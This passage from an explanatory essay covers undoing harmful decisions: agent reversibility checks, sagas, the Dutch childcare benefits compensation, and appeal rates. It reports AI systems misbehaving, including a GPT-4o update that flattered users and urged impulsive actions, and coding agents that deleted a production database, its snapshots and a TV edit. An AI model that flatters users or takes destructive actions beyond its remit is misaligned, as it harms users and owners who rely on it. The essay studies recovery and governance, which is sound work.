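An agent's developer can also make reversibility a condition of acting. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this with a list, written by a person, of which tools undo which others and how much is lost on the way. Before the agent changes anything, the program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

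*score of a compensating step = confidence in the list entry × (1 − share lost)*

An irreversible step scores 0, and the program blocks any action that scores below 0.80. With full confidence in the entry, a flight booking that loses 10% on cancellation would score 0.9 and go ahead, while one that loses 30% would score 0.7 and be blocked.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse there, and most models did worse on the shop tasks. Blocking a purchase because it is final fails a customer who wants it to go through. Kang and colleagues caution that task scores do not measure how much harm the blocks prevented, so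 the method may be worth more or less than the scores suggest. The program also does not test the undo sequence, which may fail when someone needs it.

Rollback is rare in research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that 27 offered any form of it. That count covers correcting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, which Ding and colleagues expect to be the rarest. The survey counted publications, so it does not show how many commercial agents lack rollback.

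Restoring the earlier state can depend on what the agent recorded when it acted. Suppose an agent stores the wrong bank details for a supplier in March and someone notices in May. The company can easily correct the details, but to repair the damage it also needs to find every payment that used the wrong ones. It can do that only if the agent recorded, with each payment, which stored details it had used.

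### OpenAI withdraws a model update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

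OpenAI could restore the old model exactly because it had a complete copy and the authority to put it back, but it could not return users to the situation they had been in on 23 April. For example, if a user had sent her sister a furious message with the chatbot's encouragement, the sister would still have read it. OpenAI's account does not mention any attempt to correct answers that the withdrawn model had already given.

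The rollback also had a downside for users who had done nothing rash. The update was meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, among other things, and restoring the earlier version removed those changes too.

### An agent deletes a course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with data engineering courses. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another of his websites to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and wanted the two sites to share infrastructure. Claude advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Grigorev gives his own account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his alexeyondata blog.

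Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services to match a written description. Fortune (2026) reports that, because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the real parts from those that were safe to delete. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates, but it ran a Terraform command that deleted the live system, including the network, the services and a database with two and a half years of records. The command also deleted the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups.

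Grigorev got the database back within about a day, with help from AWS support. By the standard of *Can You Undo It?*, the deletion was hard to recover from but not irreversible. A record of the prior state still existed, but he could not restore it himself. His own snapshots were no use because the command that destroyed the database could also destroy them. A copy in a separate account that the agent could not access would have survived. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev takes responsibility for the failure and puts more weight on limiting what an agent can reach than on trying to block every dangerous command.

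The earlier state cannot always be fully restored. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent, which had access to a production server and reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season. Months of work were lost, and the show could not air.

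### What rollback costs

The most visible drawback is the storage required. If the insurer's database takes up 500 gigabytes, keeping a full nightly copy for 30 days requires 15 terabytes. Making a copy once a week and relying on the log for the days in between would cut the total to about 2.5 terabytes, but restoring would take longer because the database might have to replay almost a week of changes. The insurer also has to practise restoring from time to time, since a copy that nobody has tried to load may be damaged or incomplete.

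Keeping old copies creates a privacy problem. If a former customer has her records deleted and the insurer then loads a copy made before the deletion, the records come back. The insurer has to keep a list of deletions and reapply them after each restoration.

Checkpoints slow an agent down. If saving one takes two seconds and the agent takes 300 actions, the checkpoints add ten minutes to the job. Saving only before the 40 actions that change something would add 80 seconds, but the developer would have to know which actions those are, and the disputed labels show that this is not always obvious. Checking whether a payment has gone through before trying again also takes time, but on the four UndoBench tasks where Sah and colleagues compared the methods after a lost confirmation, checking first raised the newer models' recovery from 43% to 75%.

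Restoring an old copy erases more later work the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. The insurer's staff made 600 changes in the eight hours before they discovered the cancellations, or 75 an hour. At that rate, if they had taken a week to find out, loading the old copy would have erased 12,600 changes to undo 4,000 cancellations. They would have had to reverse the cancellations one by one instead, and by then many of the customers would have found another insurer.

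## Compensating for effects that cannot be restored

When an organisation cannot put things back as they were, it can still take a new action that offsets the harm. Database researchers worked out a method for this in the 1980s, and designers of AI agents now use it.

### Sagas

To make a long process all-or-nothing, a database normally locks the records it touches until it finishes. A program that waits for a customer to choose each of five flights could therefore keep other customers from booking for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a process, which they call a saga, into steps T1 to Tn. Each step takes effect at once and releases its locks. Each also has a compensating step, C1 to Cn, in case the saga cannot finish. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

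*T1, T2, …, Tn*

*T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1*

In the second sequence, the saga fails after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The saga is complete once its last step succeeds, so that step needs a compensating step only if someone may want to cancel the whole saga later.

Suppose a program organises a workshop for 40 people.

| Step | What the program does | Compensating step | What remains |
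|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Books a room at a hotel | Cancels the booking | Nothing, if cancellation is still free |
| 2 | Pays a €1,000 deposit | Obtains a refund | A €50 fee |
| 3 | Emails the date and place to the participants | Sends a correction | People have read the first email, and some have bought train tickets |
| 4 | Orders lunch | None needed | – |

The caterer is fully booked, so step 4 fails. The program sends the correction, gets the deposit back and cancels the room. The hotel's calendar looks as it did before, but the company has lost €50 and some participants hold useless tickets. Undoing the steps in reverse order makes sense because later steps tend to rely on earlier ones. If the program cancelled the room first, the participants would go on planning to attend a workshop with no venue.

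The program needs the booking number to cancel the booking, the amount paid to refund it, and the list of recipients to send them a correction. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, when each step ends, the system logs how to compensate for it. The system also logs the decision to abandon the saga (the whole sequence of steps) before it starts compensating. If the computer crashes after the correction has gone out, the system can read the log when it restarts and continue with the refund.

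### Why compensation is not an inverse

Garcia-Molina and Salem use a case like this to explain that a compensating step undoes what an action meant but need not return the database to its earlier state. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations and a program adds one, making 81. Five other people book before the program cancels. Restoring the old value of 80 would erase their bookings, so the compensating step has to subtract one from the current 86.

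Correcting the seat count may not undo every effect of a reservation. If the program had taken the last seat, the airline might have turned away a customer who then went by train, and cancelling the reservation would not reverse that. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compare what happened with a hypothetical history in which the original transaction never ran. They require compensation to leave the database consistent, but the result may differ from that hypothetical history because other people's transactions stay in force.

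Their everyday example is a customer who returns something she bought. The sale may have prompted the shop to order a replacement from its supplier and add her to a mailing list. Reversing the sale doesn't settle whether she gets cash or store credit, whether the shop cancels the order or whether it keeps her address. Whoever writes the compensating step is therefore making policy, and partly deciding who bears the remaining loss.

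Other people can also see a saga's results before it finishes. If a program takes €1,000 out of one account and pays it into another an hour later, an auditor who looks in between will find money missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose recording the money in the database as in transit, so that the records are accurate at every stage. The workshop program could similarly mark its first email "provisional", so that fewer people would buy tickets.

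### When the compensating step fails

The refund may fail too, for instance because the card has expired. Korth and colleagues hold that compensation must finish once it has begun, since abandoning it halfway makes no sense. But retrying the same step may produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest giving the program a second way to reach the same result, such as a bank transfer, or having a person repair the faulty step. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but think it practical because the saga holds no locks in the meantime, so other transactions can proceed while the customer waits for the refund.

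If the program compensates in strict reverse order, a stuck refund can also keep it from cancelling the room. If free cancellation ends at 6 p.m. and the refund still hasn't gone through, the company will have to pay for the room as well. Garcia-Molina and Salem relax the order for steps that ran in parallel, and a designer can do the same for any two compensating steps that don't depend on each other. Each refund request also needs a key that stops a retry from paying twice.

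Sometimes it is better to continue than to compensate. If every remaining step will succeed if the program retries it enough times, the saga can always finish and needs no compensating steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a bank calculating interest on its accounts, where a failure on one account need not affect the rest. The workshop program could have tried a second caterer. Telling the 40 people to bring sandwiches would also have been cheaper than cancelling.

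### Putting irreversible steps last

Compensating for a step costs something only if the step succeeds and a later one fails. The expected loss from a saga is therefore

*expected loss = sum over all steps of (loss that compensation leaves × probability that the step succeeds and a later step fails)*

Suppose the caterer is full one time in five, nothing else fails, and a mistaken invitation wastes €400 in train tickets. In the original order, the expected loss is 0.2 × (€50 + €400), or €90 per workshop. If the program instead books the room, orders lunch, pays the deposit and then sends the email, a full caterer costs nothing, because the program only has to cancel the room. The last step adds nothing to the expected loss, however much undoing it would cost, because no later step can fail. An action that nobody can undo therefore naturally belongs there.

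If two steps are irreversible, only one can come last, and it may fail after the other has been completed. A traveller who needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket should usually start with whichever is more likely to sell out, though a large difference in price could reverse the order. The problem does not arise if the final step can be retried until it succeeds.

Careful ordering also doesn't help when someone discovers a mistake after every step has succeeded. Korth and colleagues include such cases among those compensation has to handle, where the system detected no error in the transaction but somebody later found that it should never have happened. How much anyone can then do varies widely. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain a mistaken one, or a stop-payment message for a cheque, but concede that it may be impossible to compensate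 for firing a missile.

### Sagas for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to teams of AI agents. In its example, the agents plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000, booking a flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. If one booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones under each company's terms and replans only the affected part of the trip. A separate log records the confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and running total. Cancellation fees come out of the same budget, so after $300 in fees, the agents have $4,700 left for the new plan.

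The trip only illustrates the design. Chang and Geng's experiments, from March 2025, used four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, and no agent booked or cancelled anything. In one problem, a traffic accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which a guest, Pat, left for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A system with a wrong record of what has happened will compensate for the wrong steps, so an outside log is sensible.

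The evidence that SagaLLM works is weaker. Chang and Geng write that only their system handled the accident correctly, but they don't include any schedule it produced. Their table shows that OpenAI's o1 got everyone to the wedding photographs on time without SagaLLM. All the models they tested are also much less capable than today's.

Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions alongside their own method, on the same simulated airline, shop and telephone tasks. Agents using the simplified version had higher average task scores than agents with no safeguard in seven of the 18 combinations of model and business, and lower scores in the other 11. With the two strongest models, scores were lower in all three businesses. Task scores don't measure harm, but these results suggest that adding the mechanism can make an agent less useful.

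*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes compensation part of a larger control system. One component, the reasoning plane, decides what an agent may do, and four others enforce the decision through the company's network, identity, device and data systems. Rollback is one of six ways the reasoning plane can intervene. The system saves a checkpoint before an action leaves the company's control and keeps a "compensation transcript", a record of every action since then that had outside effects. To roll back, it returns the agent to the checkpoint and compensates for each action on the record.

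Under this design, permission to take an action includes permission to compensate for it if the condition that justified the action stops being true. An agent that was free to send the wrong invitation therefore does not have to wait for approval to correct it. The company also classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, similar to the reversibility classes for agent tools, and must explicitly authorise non-compensable actions.

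In Tallam's formal definition, a rollback restores the earlier state. That is not always possible, as Tallam acknowledges elsewhere with the example of a sent email. Tallam also leaves open how to design work so that irreversible actions wait until the checks are complete, and how to compensate for one agent's actions when other agents have been changing the same data.

This part of the architecture is so far a proposal, and Tallam reports no results for rollback. Tallam did build the decision-making component and test it with simulated agents and enforcement systems. It correctly limited delegated authority in all 5,000 random cases and typically decided in 5 to 15 microseconds.

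Public documents on agents tend to neglect repair in general. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers, manuals and other public sources. Of these, 40 clearly described controls on tools and 37 clearly described monitoring, but only two clearly described recovery and only one a way to challenge an action. The sample was not representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish.

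Shi and DiFranzo also point out that an agent's mistake may harm someone other than its user. A booking agent may cancel the travel of another passenger, who may get no notice, no reference number and no way to have the mistake corrected. Refunding the user's card would complete the saga but leave the other passenger stranded.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands has been running one of the largest efforts to compensate people for wrong official decisions. Working parents there can claim a benefit towards the cost of a nursery or childminder. The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, paid it in advance and checked parents' entitlement afterwards. Over more than a decade, it wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, often reclaiming whole years of benefit at a time, and treated many of them as fraudsters.

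From 2013 the Belastingdienst used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores by hand. In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the Belastingdienst €2.75 million the following year.

People made the other choices. A fraud team targeted childminding agencies it suspected and stopped the benefits of all the parents who used them, without first establishing that any particular parent had done anything wrong. In the case that exposed the affair, about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven lost their benefits this way. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, then refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

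Officials and judges interpreted the law in a way that made small errors ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a mother received €9,000 in benefit and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her share, the authority could reclaim the full €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. A fairer risk model would have spared some families but subjected others to the same rule.

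In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee held ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts responsible. The government resigned in January 2021.

A few days after the report, the government promised every parent recognised as a victim at least €30,000, whatever they had lost. Parents with larger losses could have their whole file assessed and then apply to a committee for further damages. The state also cancelled victims' debts to public bodies, paid off many of their private debts, and gave their children between €2,000 and €10,000 each, depending on age.

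Early estimates put the number of victims at around 26,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had registered by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The government had set aside about €500 million in early 2020, but by 2024 official estimates of the total cost were more than ten times that. Five years after the operation began, officials were still assessing individual losses.

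### Flat or individual payment

A flat payment is meant to be quick. The Dutch government promised parents who registered by mid-February 2021 that it would pay them before May. It only had to establish whether each applicant was a victim, but with 70,000 applicants even that took a long time. An individual assessment requires working out what each family would have had without the wrong decision, often from bank statements and payslips that are ten years old.

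The cost of each approach depends on how losses vary. Suppose four parents lost €5,000, €20,000, €40,000 and €135,000, and that assessing each file costs €8,000.

| | Flat €30,000 | Individual assessment | €30,000 at once, more after assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to parents | €120,000 | €200,000 | €235,000 |
| Cost of assessments | €0 | €32,000 | €16,000 |
| Paid beyond actual losses | €35,000 | €0 | €35,000 |
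| Losses left uncovered | €115,000 | €0 | €0 |

The flat payment costs the least, but only because it leaves the worst-hit parent with €105,000 of uncovered loss. The combined approach, which resembles the Dutch one, costs €251,000, compared with €232,000 for individual assessment. For the extra €19,000, or about 8%, every parent gets €30,000 straight away, which looks worthwhile for families in debt.

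It depends on the two parents with smaller losses not asking for an assessment. If they do, the cost rises to €267,000 and the parent who lost €135,000 waits longer. Parents have little reason not to ask when an assessment can only raise the payment, as in the Dutch scheme. A large flat sum also attracts applications from people who were not victims, and staff have to examine those too. An organisation could lessen the problem by first assessing the cases that look worst from information it already has, such as the amount it reclaimed.

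Officials can assess compensation individually by using a formula instead of estimating every loss from scratch. The standard Dutch formula returns the benefit that the authority wrongly took, adds 25% of that amount for material damage, and adds €500 for every half-year of distress, among other items. If the authority took €16,000 from a mother and her case lasted six years, she would be due €16,000 + €4,000 + €6,000, or €26,000, which the minimum raises to €30,000. If it had taken €28,000, she would get €41,000. Officials can apply such a formula fairly quickly, but it doesn't account for whether she also lost her job or her flat, so she would need the slower procedure to be compensated for those losses.

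The first part of the formula is a refund. Of the €30,000 the mother gets, €16,000 is her own money returned and €14,000 is for everything else that happened to her. An organisation that announces one round figure should state how much of it is a refund, because the total can make the organisation look more generous than it is. The same distinction applies to the repayments after Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts.

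### What money leaves in place

Many victims object that no payment can cancel the effects of a decision that took away their home or custody of a child. They are right that it cannot restore what they had. A family can rent another flat with €30,000, but the children have still changed schools, and a parent who missed three years of a child's life cannot recover that time.

It is difficult to establish how often the affair led to a child being removed from home. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020. In a later comparison with similar families, it found no sign that the affair had made child protection measures more likely overall. Debt or eviction may still have been the deciding factor in a particular family, but only someone who reads that family's file can judge.

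The objection is a good reason to offer more than money, but not to withhold money, since the family would then bear the financial loss as well. Dutch municipalities offer victims help with housing, health, work and family life as well as finances. Where a false suspicion of fraud influenced a custody decision, the parent also needs a court or child protection agency to review that decision, which a payment from the tax authority doesn't oblige anyone to do.

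Compensating for a loss and removing a decision are therefore separate duties, as they were for the refused knee claim. If the Belastingdienst pays a mother €30,000 but leaves the label "gross negligence" in her file, the next official who reads it may again refuse her a repayment plan.

An organisation that catches a wrong decision before it causes any loss owes only its removal. It may owe only compensation if the decision has lapsed and nobody can rely on it any more, or if the decision was lawful but put an unfair burden on one person for everyone else's benefit. It owes both removal and compensation when a wrong decision has caused a loss and still counts against the person somewhere. Most of the Dutch parents were in that position, because the demand for repayment had cost them money and the record behind it could go on causing harm. Removal should then usually come first, or at least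 not wait until the amount of compensation is settled, because the loss can grow every month the record stands.

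## Reversing a single decision when someone challenges it

Organisations often learn that a decision was wrong only when the person it affected objects. They then review that one case and, if the objection is sound, replace the decision.

### From the first letter to the corrected outcome

Take the patient whose insurer refused to cover her knee operation as "not medically necessary". Suppose the policy requires patients to try physiotherapy first, and the program found no record of any. In fact she had six months of it, but a previous insurer had paid for it. Reversing the refusal takes six steps.

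1. *Notice.* She has to learn about the decision. A useful letter gives the outcome, the specific reason, the program's part in it, a reference number, and the deadline and address for objections. If it gives only the phrase "not medically necessary", she may spend weeks collecting surgeons' reports when all she needs is a physiotherapist's invoices.
2. *The record.* The insurer uses the reference number to find the data, the rule and the program version behind the refusal, as they stood on that day. Running the claim through a newer version might produce a different answer without explaining the first.
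3. *Filing.* She explains the mistake and attaches the invoices. The insurer confirms the date, so that nobody can later dispute whether she met the deadline. It may also suspend the refusal in the meantime, for instance by asking the hospital not to pursue the bill.
4. *Review.* A claims handler who took no part in the refusal, and who has the power to change it, reads the file and the invoices. The tests of meaningful human involvement apply here too. If he only runs the program again on the old data, he will get the same refusal.
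5. *Replacement.* The insurer approves the operation and states that this decision replaces the refusal from its original date. Otherwise both decisions remain in the system, and another program may use the wrong one. If the claims handler rejects the objection, the patient needs his reasons and the address of the next body she can turn to.
6. *Copies.* The insurer sends the correction to everyone who received the refusal, including the hospital, the debt collector, the credit bureau and the team that runs its own renewal software, and asks each of them to confirm the change.

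The last step, telling recipients of the patient's data about the reversal, is the easiest to neglect because the patient's file already looks correct. Article 19 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell recipients about corrected personal data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But an entry reading "claim refused on 3 March" is still literally true after the reversal, so a recipient might see nothing to correct. The insurer should ask recipients to remove the entry, or at least to add a note that the refusal was reversed. It can do this only if it recorded who received the original.

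Shi and DiFranzo suggest linking every record of an AI agent's action to a single identifier. A person harmed by someone else's agent could then see the action that involved her, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to have it corrected. She would not need the full log, which might expose other people's data.

### Rights to a review

Several laws require at least part of this procedure.

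| Law | Decisions it covers | What the affected person can get | Must a human take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Significant decisions without a real human role, made under a contract or with consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her side, a chance to contest the decision | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | All significant decisions without a real human role that use personal data | The same, plus information about the decision | Yes |
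| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms' decisions about posts and accounts, with or without a human role | A free complaint for at least six months afterwards, and a reasoned answer | Yes |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | Significant decisions that rely on automated profiling | The reason, the data used, and a new evaluation if the data were wrong | No |

Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, or up to three in complex cases. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, describe the reviewer as "out of the loop" because the reviewer gets involved only if someone asks. Article 22(3) does not apply when a law authorises the automated decision, as it may for a welfare benefit. That law must instead contain "suitable" safeguards, and EU countries have chosen different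 ones.

A person may also be unable to tell whether she has this right, because it depends on whether a human had a real say in the original decision. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that no individual right lets her find that out, and they call Article 22 an unenforceable, second-class right. Two fines now make that look too pessimistic. Italy's data protection authority had already fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly for lacking the Article 22(3) safeguards for its riders. The Dutch fine against Uber is far larger, though Uber has appealed.

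The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU data law. An early draft of the member states' position dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026 but still have to negotiate the final text, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

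The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The old rule banned most significant automated decisions, with exceptions, while the new articles generally allow them, with safeguards and tighter limits on sensitive data. The lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not cover earlier decisions. Challenges now matter more, because some decisions that a person previously had to check beforehand will get human attention only if someone objects.

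The UK act also requires a review in some cases even if nobody requests one. Police forces and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This helps people who cannot object because they don't know about the decision.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users complain about a platform's decision whether or not a human took part in it. Qualified staff must supervise the response to the complaint, and the platform may not rely on automated means alone. If the complaint shows sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook,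 Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

In the United States, the rights vary by state. Minnesota's law, which has applied since July 2025, lets people question the result of automated profiling in areas such as lending, housing and insurance. A business that finds an error in the data may simply correct it and run the program again.

Colorado's new law goes further but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). After an adverse decision, people will be able to correct the data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for meaningful human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. California's privacy regulations let people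 opt out of automated decisions, but a business that provides an appeal to a human reviewer need not offer the opt-out, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### How often challenges succeed

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. These are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. For many treatments, the patient's doctor must first get the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation.

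Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

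Not all of these refusals were automated. Insurers use software to process requests, but clinical staff also review them, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The published totals do not separate automated refusals from those made by staff, so they are evidence of how appeals work but not of how accurate any program is.

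KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the apparent fall in the reversal rate from 80.7% may not be a real change. In the new data, insurers also no longer have to report how many appeals they received, which makes the percentages harder to interpret.

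Reversal rates were lower in privately run Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes (47%), and in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send a case to an independent reviewer if they uphold their own refusal. The Office of Inspector General has suggested that this makes them look more carefully at the first appeal.

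Since the Digital Services Act began to apply, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions directly to online platforms, which have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users who go to an outside body may have stronger cases, so the higher rate doesn't show that these bodies are more generous.

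The way a platform counts appeals can change the approval rate. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, received 8,288 appeals from users in the second half of 2025 and approved 3,488, or 42%. Excluding the 865 duplicate appeals raises the rate to 47%.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims. Patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80. The reversal rate is 80%, but nobody has reviewed the other 900 refusals.

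If all 900 were right, only 80 refusals (8%) were wrong, but if all 900 were wrong, 980 were, or 1,000 if the insurer also made a mistake each time it rejected an appeal. So we can tell from the appeals alone only that the number of wrong refusals is between about 80 and 1,000. It could be a little below 80, since some of the overturned refusals may have been correct on the evidence available at the time. For example, a doctor might send a missing X-ray only with the appeal.

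The 100 appeals are not a random sample, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. This tends to push the reversal rate above the error rate. But rare appeals are not always strong. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed only 6.4% of refusals in 2022, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded.

The table shows the proportion of all refusals that insurers are known to have reversed, calculated by multiplying the share of refusals appealed by the share of those appeals that succeeded. It covers the 2024 totals and three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The figures for nursing care come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), and those for the two kinds of hospital come from Henry's American Medical Association article, *OIG reports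 blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. Patients appealed about a third of the hospital refusals overall, and the table uses that share for both kinds.

| Type of request | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals reversed | Reversed share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | About a third | 43% | About 14% |
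| Long-term acute care hospital | About a third | 36% | About 12% |

The reversal rate for nursing care refusals was more than twice the rate for rehabilitation refusals. The difference in the last column is much smaller because a larger share of rehabilitation patients appealed. Neither comparison establishes which kind of refusal was wrong more often, since some refusals that patients didn't appeal may also have been wrong.

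To narrow the range, the insurer in the example could draw 100 of the 900 uncontested refusals at random and review them as carefully as it reviews appeals. If ten turned out to be wrong, the best estimate would be 90 wrong refusals among the 900. Adding the 80 reversals gives a total of 170, an error rate of 17%. Because of sampling error, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 125 to 240, but that range is much narrower than 80 to 1,000.

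The reviewers would have to ask the sampled patients for their side. If they read only the file, they would again find no record of physiotherapy and conclude that the knee refusal was correct. The insurer would also have to reverse the ten wrong refusals, even though nobody had complained about them.

The Office of Inspector General (2022) similarly reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors concluded that about 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In an earlier study, the Office had found that insurers reversed about 75% of appealed refusals between 2014 and 2016.

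The comparison is rough, because the years differ and the 75% also includes refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. The 13% may be too low, because the doctors could use only the records that insurers supplied and may have missed errors that a patient would have pointed out. It may also be too high, because Medicare's guidance was vague about which extra criteria insurers could apply, so some of the refusals counted as wrong may have been permissible. Still, the gap between 13% and 75% shows how misleading a reversal rate can be as an estimate of the error rate. Even a 13% error rate would amount to about 85,000 wrong refusals a year at these 15 insurers.

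### What a challenge costs, and who pays

Organisations that rely on challenges can argue that challenges find errors efficiently. Suppose each appeal takes a reviewer 45 minutes. The insurer spends 75 hours on the 100 appeals and corrects 80 refusals, or less than an hour per correction. Reviewing all 1,000 refusals would take 750 hours, or about four and a half hours per correction if 170 of them are wrong.

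Challenges also bring in information. The knee patient knew about her physiotherapy, which the insurer could not have discovered by checking its own data. Someone who has lost money or treatment also has a strong reason to look for the mistake, while an employee checking files at random may not be paying close attention.

But this calculation leaves out the patients' time. If each of the 100 patients spends five hours on phone calls, forms and invoices, they spend 500 hours in total, nearly seven times as long as the reviewers. The 80 whose appeals succeed spend 400 of those hours correcting mistakes they didn't make.

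People who appeal also have to wait. Those refused skilled nursing care waited around six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group. Many of these patients wait in hospital. Henry quotes the Office of Inspector General's warning that extra days there raise the risk of infections and falls, and that patients with brain injuries who wait longer for rehabilitation tend to recover less.

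Unfounded appeals also take up reviewers' time, though the 20 that fail in this example use only 15 hours. A fee would discourage some of them, but it would also discourage people with good cases and little money. The Digital Services Act has a narrower remedy in Article 23, which requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints and, if they continue, to stop processing their complaints for a while.

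Making appeals easier will usually bring in weaker ones, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose a simpler form raises the number of appeals from 100 to 300 and the number of reversals from 80 to 150. The insurer then corrects 70 more wrong refusals, spending just over two hours of extra review on each. The reversal rate falls from 80% to 50%, which a manager might mistake for a sign that people are wasting the reviewers' time.

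### People who don't complain

The most serious objection to this route is that it helps only people who can use it. In the example with 170 wrong refusals, 90 patients never appeal and get nothing. Some don't know they can appeal, and others are too ill or have given up. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports Appeals Centre Europe's complaint that platforms make only weak efforts to tell users about their rights.

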